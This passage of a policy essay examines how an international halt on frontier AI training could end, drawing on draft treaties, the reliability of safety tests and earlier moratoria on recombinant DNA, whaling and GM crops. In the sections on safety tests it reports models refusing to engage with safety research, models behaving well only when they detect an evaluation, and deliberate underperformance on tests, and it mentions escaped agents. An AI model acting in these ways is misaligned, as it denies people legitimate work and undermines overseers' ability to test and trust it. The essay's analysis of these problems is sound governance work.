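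Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has unlimited duration. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence work, controls on misuse and proliferation were strong, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. They say governments could also add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions appear in the paper but not in the treaty's article on duration.

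The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years. Only a unanimous vote of an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during those months it would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. If it tried to build superintelligence after withdrawing, the other parties could still act against it, using force as a last resort.

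*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) has the loosest wording. It describes a "Halt" that would last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". People could lift it once they had "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and until then the list of permitted activities would grow as their understanding improved. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, admit that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence. By Finke's standards their condition is very accurate, because it practically restates the ground for the halt. That also makes it hard to verify, since two honest people can look at the same experiments and disagree about whether confidence is justified.

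These proposals also differ in what happens when governments can't agree, which may matter more than the wording of the conditions. Finke's agreement can run out, which in effect puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the halt. A state that wanted to resume training could reject every condition the new organisation proposed and then refuse the extension. Under the draft treaty, disagreement leaves the halt in place, so the burden is in effect on those who want to end it. A Council member that wanted the halt to last forever would only have to withhold consent.

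Finke's default has the same weakness as the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, since training could resume after seven years even if nobody had learned anything. The argument for it is that governments may not sign anything they can't get out of.

### What could count as progress

Even if the parties agree that safety research should end the halt, they still have to say which results would be enough. Finke sketches several options. An expert council could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Or it could draw up a list of research problems, much like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and the parties would relax the cap once somebody had solved the problems on the list.

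The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof: researchers would extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned and prove that it meets a safety requirement. Finke notes that many developers treat this as intractable. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offers a less demanding approach. If researchers could list every concept a model uses and explain its outputs in terms of those concepts, they would no longer have to rely on observing its behavior.

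Tests of behaviour are the most practical option, but they can mislead, as one of Finke's examples shows. Researchers gave testers strong incentives to get harmful output from a protected model. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases, although many succeeded on some. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had beaten all ten. If the only condition for ending a halt had been that none of the original testers could beat all ten, the halt would have ended too early.

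Everyone could see when the safeguards failed in that challenge. It is harder to test whether a model would turn against its developers, because it may behave well only while somebody is checking. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Their work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found no confirmed case of sabotage. However, two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, frequently refused to engage with safety research. An exit condition would have to specify beforehand whether a refusal counts as a pass, which depends on what the evaluators want to know.

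### What a passed test is worth

A pass should reassure people only to the extent that safe models pass more often than unsafe ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people think a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that safe models pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe models pass 30% of the time.

Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe and 760 of those would pass. The other 200 would be unsafe and 60 of those would pass. So 60 of the 820 models that passed would be unsafe, which is about 7%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

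P(unsafe | pass) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

Now suppose that unsafe models often recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that 90% of them pass. Then 180 of the 940 models that passed would be unsafe, or about 19%. The probability that a model was unsafe was 20% before the test, so people would learn almost nothing from a pass. They would also learn less from a failure, which would raise that probability to only 33%, compared with 78% for the better test.

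Running more tests may not help much. Suppose people will resume training only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 0.1%. If results were independent, five passes in a row on the better test would be enough. The test that models recognise would require 103, and even a safe model would manage that only about once in 200 attempts. That test's results probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

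In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes it harder to assume that unsafe models would pass only 30% of the time. However, the 96% doesn't measure the same thing as the 90% in the example, and a safe model might also suspect a test without changing its behavior.

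Evaluators need to estimate how often unsafe models pass a safety test, and they can't do that just by testing models whose safety is in doubt. They could deliberately train some models to be unsafe and count how many the test catches. But a model that became unsafe by accident might be better at hiding it.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by arguing that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, and that developers will need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. Barnett and Scher point out that inability arguments also have a weakness, because a model might deliberately underperform on a test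 of its abilities.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited capabilities could justify continuing with models of about the same strength, but it would be a poor reason to lift a halt on much stronger ones, because it no longer holds once a model is capable enough to do harm.

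### The climber who asks for chalk

An argument in *AI Safety* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, implies that passing even excellent tests would be a poor reason to resume training. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she will fall anyway and a fall from higher up could kill her.

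They think AI may be in the same position, for four reasons:

1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before it first fails.
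4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people shouldn't do the safety work. Cappelen and his co-authors find this conclusion highly implausible, but they think it is surprisingly hard to say which premise is false. The argument applies to a halt because passing a safety test would let developers go on to a more powerful system, which would do more damage when it failed.

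Most people who work on AI safety would reject the first premise, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, which limits how reliable it can get. They also think near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage even by acting at random. Even if AI helped build the safeguards and they kept pace with the danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

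The strength of this reply depends on whether there is a limit to how reliable AI can become. Suppose the first new generation of AI has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and safety research halves the chance with every generation after that. The chance of a failure ever happening would then be only about 19%, however many generations follow, so the first premise would be false. But if human error kept the chance from falling below 1% per generation, a failure would become more likely than not after at most 69 generations. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. The philosophers offer good reasons to doubt that safeguards can become perfect, but those reasons do not show that a failure is certain.

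Another problem is that Cappelen and colleagues compare only the first failures. They discuss a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be on the town and will kill far more people, yet you should obviously save the village. They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that AI that seems safer might attract more investment and bring the final disaster forward. That is possible, but the conclusion then depends on guesses about investment. They also accept that some measures, like fixing handles to the rock face in their climbing analogy, make a fall both less likely and less severe, and could be a great idea.

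A reader on the discussion site LessWrong, commenting under *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, objected that the main safety measure people now argue for is a halt. Unlike chalk, which helps a climber go higher, a halt keeps her where she is. The paper's argument could accommodate this objection, since the paper lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow. If all four of the argument's premises were true, the halt should never end, regardless of test results.

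A weaker form of the argument, which doesn't assume that failure is certain, does matter for exit conditions. In the previous example, a model that passes the better test still has a 7% chance of being unsafe. Suppose developers build a series of new models, each with the same chance of being unsafe before testing, and release each one that passes. The chance that at least one of ten released models is unsafe is about 53%. With the test that models recognise, it is about 88%. A government might accept a 7% risk from one model but not a 53% risk from ten. An exit condition therefore has to limit the risk from the whole series of models it allows, either by requiring more of each model or by setting a total that developers may not exceed.

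### Who decides whether the condition holds

Someone has to judge all of this evidence. AI developers know the most about their own models, and nobody else can produce most of the evidence, but they lose money for as long as a halt lasts. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to satisfy an exit condition "irrespective of the intent behind it". A company could train its models on material that resembles the test, or propose an easier test and claim it is better. Hahn noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days before it published its essay. He thinks outsiders should be wary of any rules based mainly on what the leading companies prefer.

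A developer might also want the halt to continue. If one company has the best model on the market when training stops, the halt protects it from competitors, and it can prolong that protection by repeatedly asking for more safety research. Anyone who looks only for attempts to lower the standard for ending the halt would miss this.

An independent council of experts has less money at stake, but governments would have to choose its members, and that choice could decide the result. Finke thinks a survey of AI experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A few stubborn dissenters could therefore prevent the "established consensus" that Scher and colleagues require, or governments could secure it by leaving them off the council. Experts can also shift the standard without bad intent, since they have a reason to keep asking for more studies if they expect to be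 blamed for a catastrophe but not for a cure delayed by ten years.

The experts may not understand what they approve, either. In the past, writing a good safety case usually required understanding the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this no longer holds when people work under time pressure and AI writes some of the documents. They want each decision-maker to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

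This proposal would make it harder for a council to approve a safety case that no human had really understood. It could also become a reason never to resume training, because an official who didn't want to approve a model could always find something about it they didn't understand. Barrett and colleagues remark that an inability to understand highly advanced AI may be useful to understand. Some supporters of a halt would take that inability as a reason to continue the halt.

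Governments would probably make the final decision, since only they can enforce an international halt. They may have legitimate reasons to disagree with an expert council. One may worry most about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and each may be more or less cautious than the experts. But a government's view of the evidence is also likely to depend on its position in the AI race. A country that is behind could use a long halt to catch up in chips, which would give it a reason to find every safety case inadequate. A country that is ahead might call the same cases conclusive. These positions could be reversed if the leader feared losing its advantage soon after training resumed.

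A veto makes such behaviour easy. Under the draft treaty, China or the United States could each keep the halt going without having to explain what evidence would satisfy it, much as opponents of commercial whaling have kept a moratorium in force through decades of argument over the science. Under Finke's agreement, a government that wanted to resume training could instead block agreement on the conditions and wait for the five years to pass. He suggests that if unanimity looks too unlikely, the parties could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough. They would have to choose the group before anyone knew what the evidence would be, and a government that expected to be outvoted might not sign.

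## What ended earlier moratoria that were declared for lack of evidence?

Researchers and governments have halted other activities because they knew too little about the harm, and some of those halts are old enough to show what happened to their exit conditions. In 1974 biologists stopped certain genetic experiments for seven months. In 1982 governments voted to stop commercial whaling, and the ban is still in force. From 1999 to 2003 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Three cases can't establish how often a given kind of halt works, but they show several ways a halt can end or fail to end.

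### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually copied the result, recombinant DNA, by putting it into the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so nobody knew where a new gene might end up. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

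In July 1974 an eleven-member committee chaired by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The letter called for a halt, and it is a very clear example of doing so for lack of evidence. The committee wrote that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any experimental data existed.

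They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments with ordinary animal DNA, and the rest of molecular biology went on as before.

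The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg's committee didn't define "better" or "adequate", but it asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a body that would oversee experiments on the hazards, develop methods of containment and write guidelines. The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year to review progress. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

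About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They knew little more about the hazards than Berg's committee had known the previous July. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. Scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or people.

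The progress was in containment. Participants realised they could engineer bacteria, and the pieces of DNA that carry new genes into them, so that neither could easily multiply outside a laboratory. They thought this could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". The new strains weren't ready, but people were working on them and expected them soon.

So the scientists ended the halt through the second half of Berg's exit condition, and partly on a promise. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead as long as the containment matched the estimated risk, for which they set out four levels:

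| Level | The experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | It creates a new type of organism, but probably not a more harmful one | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | The organism could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
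| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

In effect, the scientists replaced the halt with a smaller one and a list of conditions. They still ruled out copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made harmful products. Work with most animal viruses, and with DNA from warm-blooded animals, required the weakened bacteria, so it had to wait until somebody had built and tested them.

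They also wrote that protection should be strictest at first and change as people learned more. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, their recommendations became the model for the NIH's 1976 guidelines. The NIH relaxed those guidelines in stages from the late 1970s, as experience grew and the feared outbreaks didn't happen.

Most of the evidence that this research was fairly harmless therefore came after the halt, from doing the research. That gives some support to the claim that AI safety research requires continued frontier development. But the biologists had a credible plan for working with the hazard before they understood it. AI developers would need a safeguard comparable to a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, and OpenAI's escaped agents suggest that they don't have one yet.

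### What the biologists left out

The halt could end after seven months because the scientists had asked only whether they could do these experiments in a laboratory without spreading something dangerous. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha (2015), who study science and its place in society, argue that this narrow focus was also the problem. In their view, the scientists reached agreement at the meeting partly by setting aside three subjects: the release of engineered organisms into the environment, the use of the technology as a weapon, and the ethics of human genetic engineering.

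All three issues came back. Europeans have fought over genetically modified crops for decades. In 2012, a Dutch researcher wanted to publish his results after making a flu virus capable of causing a pandemic. Several rounds of scientific review had hardly questioned whether he should do the research at all, but now people worried that terrorists could use it. In 2015, a group of scientists and ethicists invoked Asilomar when they called for a moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit. Jasanoff and her co-authors responded that knowing more about the technique wouldn't tell anyone whether to use it on future generations, and that citizens should decide.

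The defence of Asilomar's narrow scope is that nobody could have agreed on anything broader. The hundred and fifty scientists there could judge whether a weakened bacterium was likely to survive outside the laboratory, but they had no special authority on whether parents should alter their children's genes, and no experiment would have settled that question. If they had needed to answer it before resuming work on bacteria, the halt might well have lasted until somebody broke it. Asilomar also took its question from Berg's committee, which had written only about biological and ecological hazards.

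This seems a good defence of the meeting itself, but a weaker one of what some scientists did with the result. Jasanoff and her co-authors report that a few years later, scientists on the US committee overseeing recombinant DNA research tried to end the ban on releasing engineered organisms without asking for an environmental impact assessment, because they considered the matter purely technical. The meeting's conclusion was about laboratories, so it didn't justify skipping the assessment. Anyone who ends a halt on frontier training because a model has passed a safety test could make the same mistake, by treating the test as an answer to people who had objected on other grounds.

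### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is a body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. In 1982 it voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season.

Governments had mixed reasons for the whaling moratorium from the beginning. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, they were struggling to agree on catch limits because the scientific information was too uncertain for the rules then in use. They also had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Research could remove only the first reason. When the Commission looked back on its decision in the *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), it gave only the first kind of reason, that the old rules for managing whale stocks had proved deficient.

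Paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, the treaty's annex of binding rules, sets the condition for ending the moratorium. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* records that the zero catch limits would be "kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, the Commission would assess how the decision had affected whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

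This clause includes a date and a source of evidence, which most proposals for an AI halt lack. But it only obliges governments to *consider* other limits. It doesn't state how many whales would be enough, and the limits stay at zero unless three-quarters of the votes are for changing them. The burden of proof therefore fell on the countries that wanted to hunt, and they had to persuade governments that could vote no for any reason.

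The Commission's Scientific Committee spent over eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a new way of setting catch limits. Its members knew that their data on whales were poor and would probably stay poor, so they looked for a method that would be safe anyway. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the procedure allowed no catch from a population that had fallen below 54% of its size before hunting began, and its quotas would let populations grow to more than 70% of that size. The committee, which had about a hundred members, backed the procedure unanimously.

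The Commission kept the ban for another year at its 1992 meeting in Glasgow, but the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that the compromise seemed to bring commercial whaling a step closer. At its next meeting, in Kyoto in May 1993, the Commission declined to adopt the procedure.

Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as the committee's chair. He told The Independent that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political", and asked in his resignation letter what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice with contempt. He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have lifted the ban. Governments would still have had to agree on how to inspect whaling fleets and whether whales could be killed humanely.

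*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader's reply in The Independent, asked whether Hammond expected a minority of nations intent on whaling to dominate the Commission. The reader also said that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its computer simulations were right. That was a fair scientific challenge, which more research could have met. The question about the Commission was about who should decide, and it was fair too, because Hammond's committee couldn't settle whether people should kill whales at all by calculating how many they could kill without depleting the stock.

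### Four exit conditions in one afternoon

The British government's account of the Kyoto meeting shows that the same ban on whaling could have several grounds. According to Hansard (1993), the record of parliamentary debates, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told the House of Commons three days after the meeting that keeping the moratorium had been the "prime purpose" of Britain and its allies. He said that Britain could not accept the scientists' procedure as a basis for lifting the ban until it was satisfied with everything else, including inspection and, "crucially", humane methods of killing. He would not discuss a return to whaling until somebody had found a much more humane method.

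Gummer's condition depended on inventing a better way to kill whales. Simon Hughes's depended on counting them, because he wanted scientific proof that the stocks of *all* whale species were growing and could sustain hunting. Gavin Strang, for the opposition, thought that quotas were unenforceable and that whalers would flout them, so he saw no alternative to a complete ban. Glenda Jackson set no condition. She called humane whaling a contradiction in terms and asked for a total and permanent ban.

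Gummer refused Jackson's request. He said the Commission "is clearly set up to manage whaling, not to abolish it", and that Britain could hardly tell Norway to honour the treaty while ignoring the treaty's purpose. He warned that attacking that basic purpose would make it very difficult to keep Norway and Japan under control. This was a practical reason to base the moratorium on lack of evidence, whatever one's private view, since the whaling countries had agreed to manage stocks but never to stop whaling for good. The drawback was that they could complain, as Hammond did, when the evidence arrived and nothing changed.

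### Twelve years on inspection

The Commission did accept the scientists' procedure soon afterwards, but it would not lift the ban without a wider Revised Management Scheme, with inspectors and observers to make sure that whalers kept to their limits. This was reasonable, because a safe catch limit does not protect whales if hunters exceed it. A safety-based halt on AI training would also need to end in rules that somebody can enforce.

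A working group began on the scheme in 1994. By 2001 governments were still discussing how many observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every dead whale, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair, Henrik Fischer, proposed a package that would have ended the ban on a fixed date and, for perhaps the first five years, allowed whaling only in national waters. Some governments found its inspection and animal welfare measures too weak, and others objected to how it divided the costs.

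According to the International Whaling Commission, some governments also objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium. The Commission had presented the scheme as a requirement for resuming whaling, so this objection is the best evidence that the ban continued after its stated ground no longer applied. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the ban, but it fell short of even a simple majority, with 23 votes for, 29 against and 5 abstentions. A year later the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work.

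Some of the scientific doubts were sincere. Hansard (1995) records the British government telling Parliament that people had questioned Norwegian scientists' estimate of minke whale numbers in the north-east Atlantic, although the Scientific Committee had endorsed it as the best available. An opponent of whaling could honestly think the numbers were still too uncertain. When a ban rests on several grounds, the people voting on it don't have to say which ones they are relying on, so an outsider can't easily tell which is keeping the ban in place.

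The whaling countries avoided the ban in different ways. Norway objected to it, as the treaty allows, so the ban doesn't bind Norway. In 1993 it allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales, 160 of them commercially. Japan hunted under scientific research permits from 1987 and sold the meat. It then left the Commission, and the Peace Palace Library reports that it planned to resume commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019.

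Iceland left the treaty in 1992 and rejoined about ten years later with a reservation, a formal statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e), the moratorium. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the protests. Mexico refused to regard Iceland as a party to the treaty, and the Netherlands described the moratorium as "fundamental and longstanding". When governments adopted the moratorium, they had agreed to review it by 1990.

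The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986, but credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. The moratorium remains in place, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, a US government page. People who care about whales may reasonably think it has turned out very well. It failed as a conditional halt, because the countries that had waited for the scientists' answer learned that the answer wouldn't determine whether the moratorium ended. A government that remembers this may hesitate to sign a halt on AI training with a similar review clause.

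### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Nobody declared the European moratorium on approving genetically modified crops. Companies needed EU approval before they could sell such a crop, and approvals stopped from June 1999 to August 2003. When the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the EU denied that a moratorium existed, but a WTO panel found that it did. According to the WTO's summary of the dispute, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, five member states or the European Commission, or both, had blocked every pending application through action or inaction.

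The EU never declared its halt on approving genetically modified organisms, so the halt had no official ground. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, the EU argued in general terms that it was defending governments' right to allow these organisms onto the market only after carefully assessing the risks. But the approval procedure was meant to make that assessment, and the halt kept it from finishing. The halt also had no written condition for ending, so a company could submit every study that regulators asked for and still not learn what would get it a decision.

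The panel issued its ruling in September 2006. According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delays", as had the EU's handling of 24 of the 27 individual products it examined. The panel treated the moratorium as a choice to postpone decisions on crops, so it didn't assess whether the moratorium had enough scientific evidence behind it. It also didn't rule that the crops were safe or that Europe had to accept them. Europe could still reject a crop if it gave reasons, but it had to reach a decision. The halt had ended before the ruling, in 2004, when the EU started approving crops again under stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

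Six member states had gone further and banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. These bans raised the question of how long a government may prohibit something because it doesn't yet know enough, which is the most important question for a conditional halt.

### The four requirements of Article 5.7

The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, has a rule about this. Normally a government must have sufficient scientific evidence for any restriction it imposes on trade to protect health. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures, which a government may adopt and keep only if it meets four requirements:

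1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The first two requirements apply when a government adopts the measure, and the other two apply for as long as it keeps the measure. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a measure that fails any one of the four is unlawful under the article.

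The European national bans failed the first requirement, that the scientific evidence be insufficient. According to the WTO's summary of an earlier dispute over Japanese restrictions on apples, evidence is insufficient if its quantity or quality doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Public controversy or some remaining doubt isn't enough. The panel saw nothing to suggest that the evidence on the banned crops was too thin for a risk assessment, and none of the governments had based its ban on one. They could have assessed the risk, so not knowing it didn't justify the bans.

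Elisa Vecchione objects to this line of cases in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence*. A government that wants to act with precaution has to prove to a court that proof is lacking, which she regards as close to a contradiction and as a barrier to precaution in practice. Her criticism has some force where experts disagree about whether they know enough. It would matter less for frontier AI, where METR's review of Anthropic's risk report has already documented how far the evidence falls short. (The SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI training, so this is only a comparison.)

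Japan lost a different case on the third and fourth requirements. It let in certain fruits and nuts only if exporters showed separately for each variety that their pest treatment worked. Japan argued that this was at least a valid provisional measure. The Appellate Body disagreed because the information Japan had collected didn't address the central question of whether varieties differ in ways that change how well the treatment works. The judges accepted that a government doesn't have to get results by a certain date, but said it must look for information that bears on the risk.

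The review had no fixed time limit. A reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the missing information is to obtain. Japan could have obtained it relatively easily, so it had taken too long, even though the duty to review had existed only since January 1995.

By this standard, a provisional halt could last for decades if the research were hard enough. It would become unlawful if the government stopped the research, researched a different question, or never reviewed the results. Under a rule like Article 5.7, those who impose a halt must keep doing this work to maintain it, whereas the whaling treaty and the draft AI treaty of Scher and colleagues leave a halt in place by default.

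The EU also made the broader argument to the WTO panel that the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law. The United States replied that precaution has no single agreed formulation and so couldn't be a rule. The panel declined to settle this, but it quoted an earlier appeal ruling that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when the damage to human health could be irreversible. Under the same ruling, though, the principle can't by itself justify a measure that breaks the agreement's specific rules.

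### A ban that needed no proof of risk

Governments don't have to rely on science if they have another reason. The EU generally prohibits the sale of products made from seals, because many Europeans think it wrong to kill seals cruelly and don't want to take part in the trade as customers. When Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the WTO, the EU answered that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, a ground for restricting trade under the GATT, the main trade treaty.

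Canada argued that the EU first had to show a risk by stating exactly how much suffering it considers acceptable and then proving that seal hunts cause more. Canada thought the EU couldn't do this, because Europeans tolerate similar suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts. In 2014 the Appellate Body rejected the argument. It reasoned that scientific methods of assessing risk suit a danger to health but don't help much in identifying what a community believes to be right and wrong. The EU didn't have to define its moral standard precisely, and it could protect seals more strictly than deer.

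The EU still needed evidence, but of a different kind. The panel that first heard the case examined the history of the law, other European rules on animal welfare, international agreements and, with some reservations, opinion surveys. It concluded that Europeans regarded animal welfare as a moral matter. Evidence about Europeans' views might have overturned that conclusion, but research on seals could not have.

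The EU lost on another point, its exception for seals hunted by Inuit and other indigenous communities. In practice, this gave seal products from Greenland a better chance in the European market than those from Canada and Norway. According to the WTO's summary of the case (2021), the ban was "necessary to protect public morals", but the EU had failed to justify the way it applied the exception. The EU kept the ban and tightened its exceptions. It set out to drop the exception for hunts that manage fish stocks and to make the indigenous exception depend on how hunters treat the animals.

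Some trade lawyers thought the ruling made moral bans too hard to check. In an online discussion, *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014), one asked how exporters could learn what they must do to enter a market if the government need not name a risk or a standard. Nor could anyone say whether the ban went further than necessary. An exporting country can at least demand to see the research behind a ban under Article 5.7, but against a moral ban it can mostly only point to cases that the government treats differently.

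Hansard records that in the 1993 whaling debate, the British MP Paul Flynn asked whether Britain would look less hypocritical to Norway and Japan if it banned fox hunting. Gummer replied that whales, unlike foxes, were an international resource and a threatened species. Yet a few minutes earlier he had accepted that there were reasonable stocks of minke whales, the species Norway wanted to hunt. If he had said instead that killing whales for profit was wrong, the number of minkes wouldn't have mattered, but he would have had to explain why Britain still allowed fox hunting.

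## Have AI companies kept to halts tied to safety conditions?

The moratorium on commercial whaling continued even after scientists developed the method for setting catch limits that governments had lacked. A company that promises to halt training until it has certain safeguards might instead resume before it has them. The company writes the promise, judges whether it has met the condition, and can rewrite the promise if keeping it becomes too expensive. Anthropic published the first detailed promise of this kind and later withdrew part of it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, which provides some evidence of how these companies behave once a halt has begun.

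### The if-then rule of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the central rule, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. The rule covered training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them.

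Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set. ASL-3 was stricter and was meant mainly to keep people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what much stronger models would require.

The condition for ending this halt was fairly practical. Training could continue once Anthropic had put the listed safeguards in place, without anyone having to agree on the probability of extinction or on whether researchers had solved alignment.

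Looking back, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and that other companies would copy it. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the required safeguards became too demanding for one company.

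The first two hopes partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first model to need that level, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic could meet the requirement without stopping because it had developed filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and it says the policy made it build them. This is decent evidence that a voluntary rule can change a company's behaviour when the safeguards are practical.

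But by then Anthropic had loosened the rule. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including tests that would warn of it, before training any model that needed ASL-3. It released Opus 4 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4.

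Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public history of the policy's versions, which records that the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, and it may have been, but the company made it in the same month that ASL-3 first applied.

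### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that withdrew the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now sets itself safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

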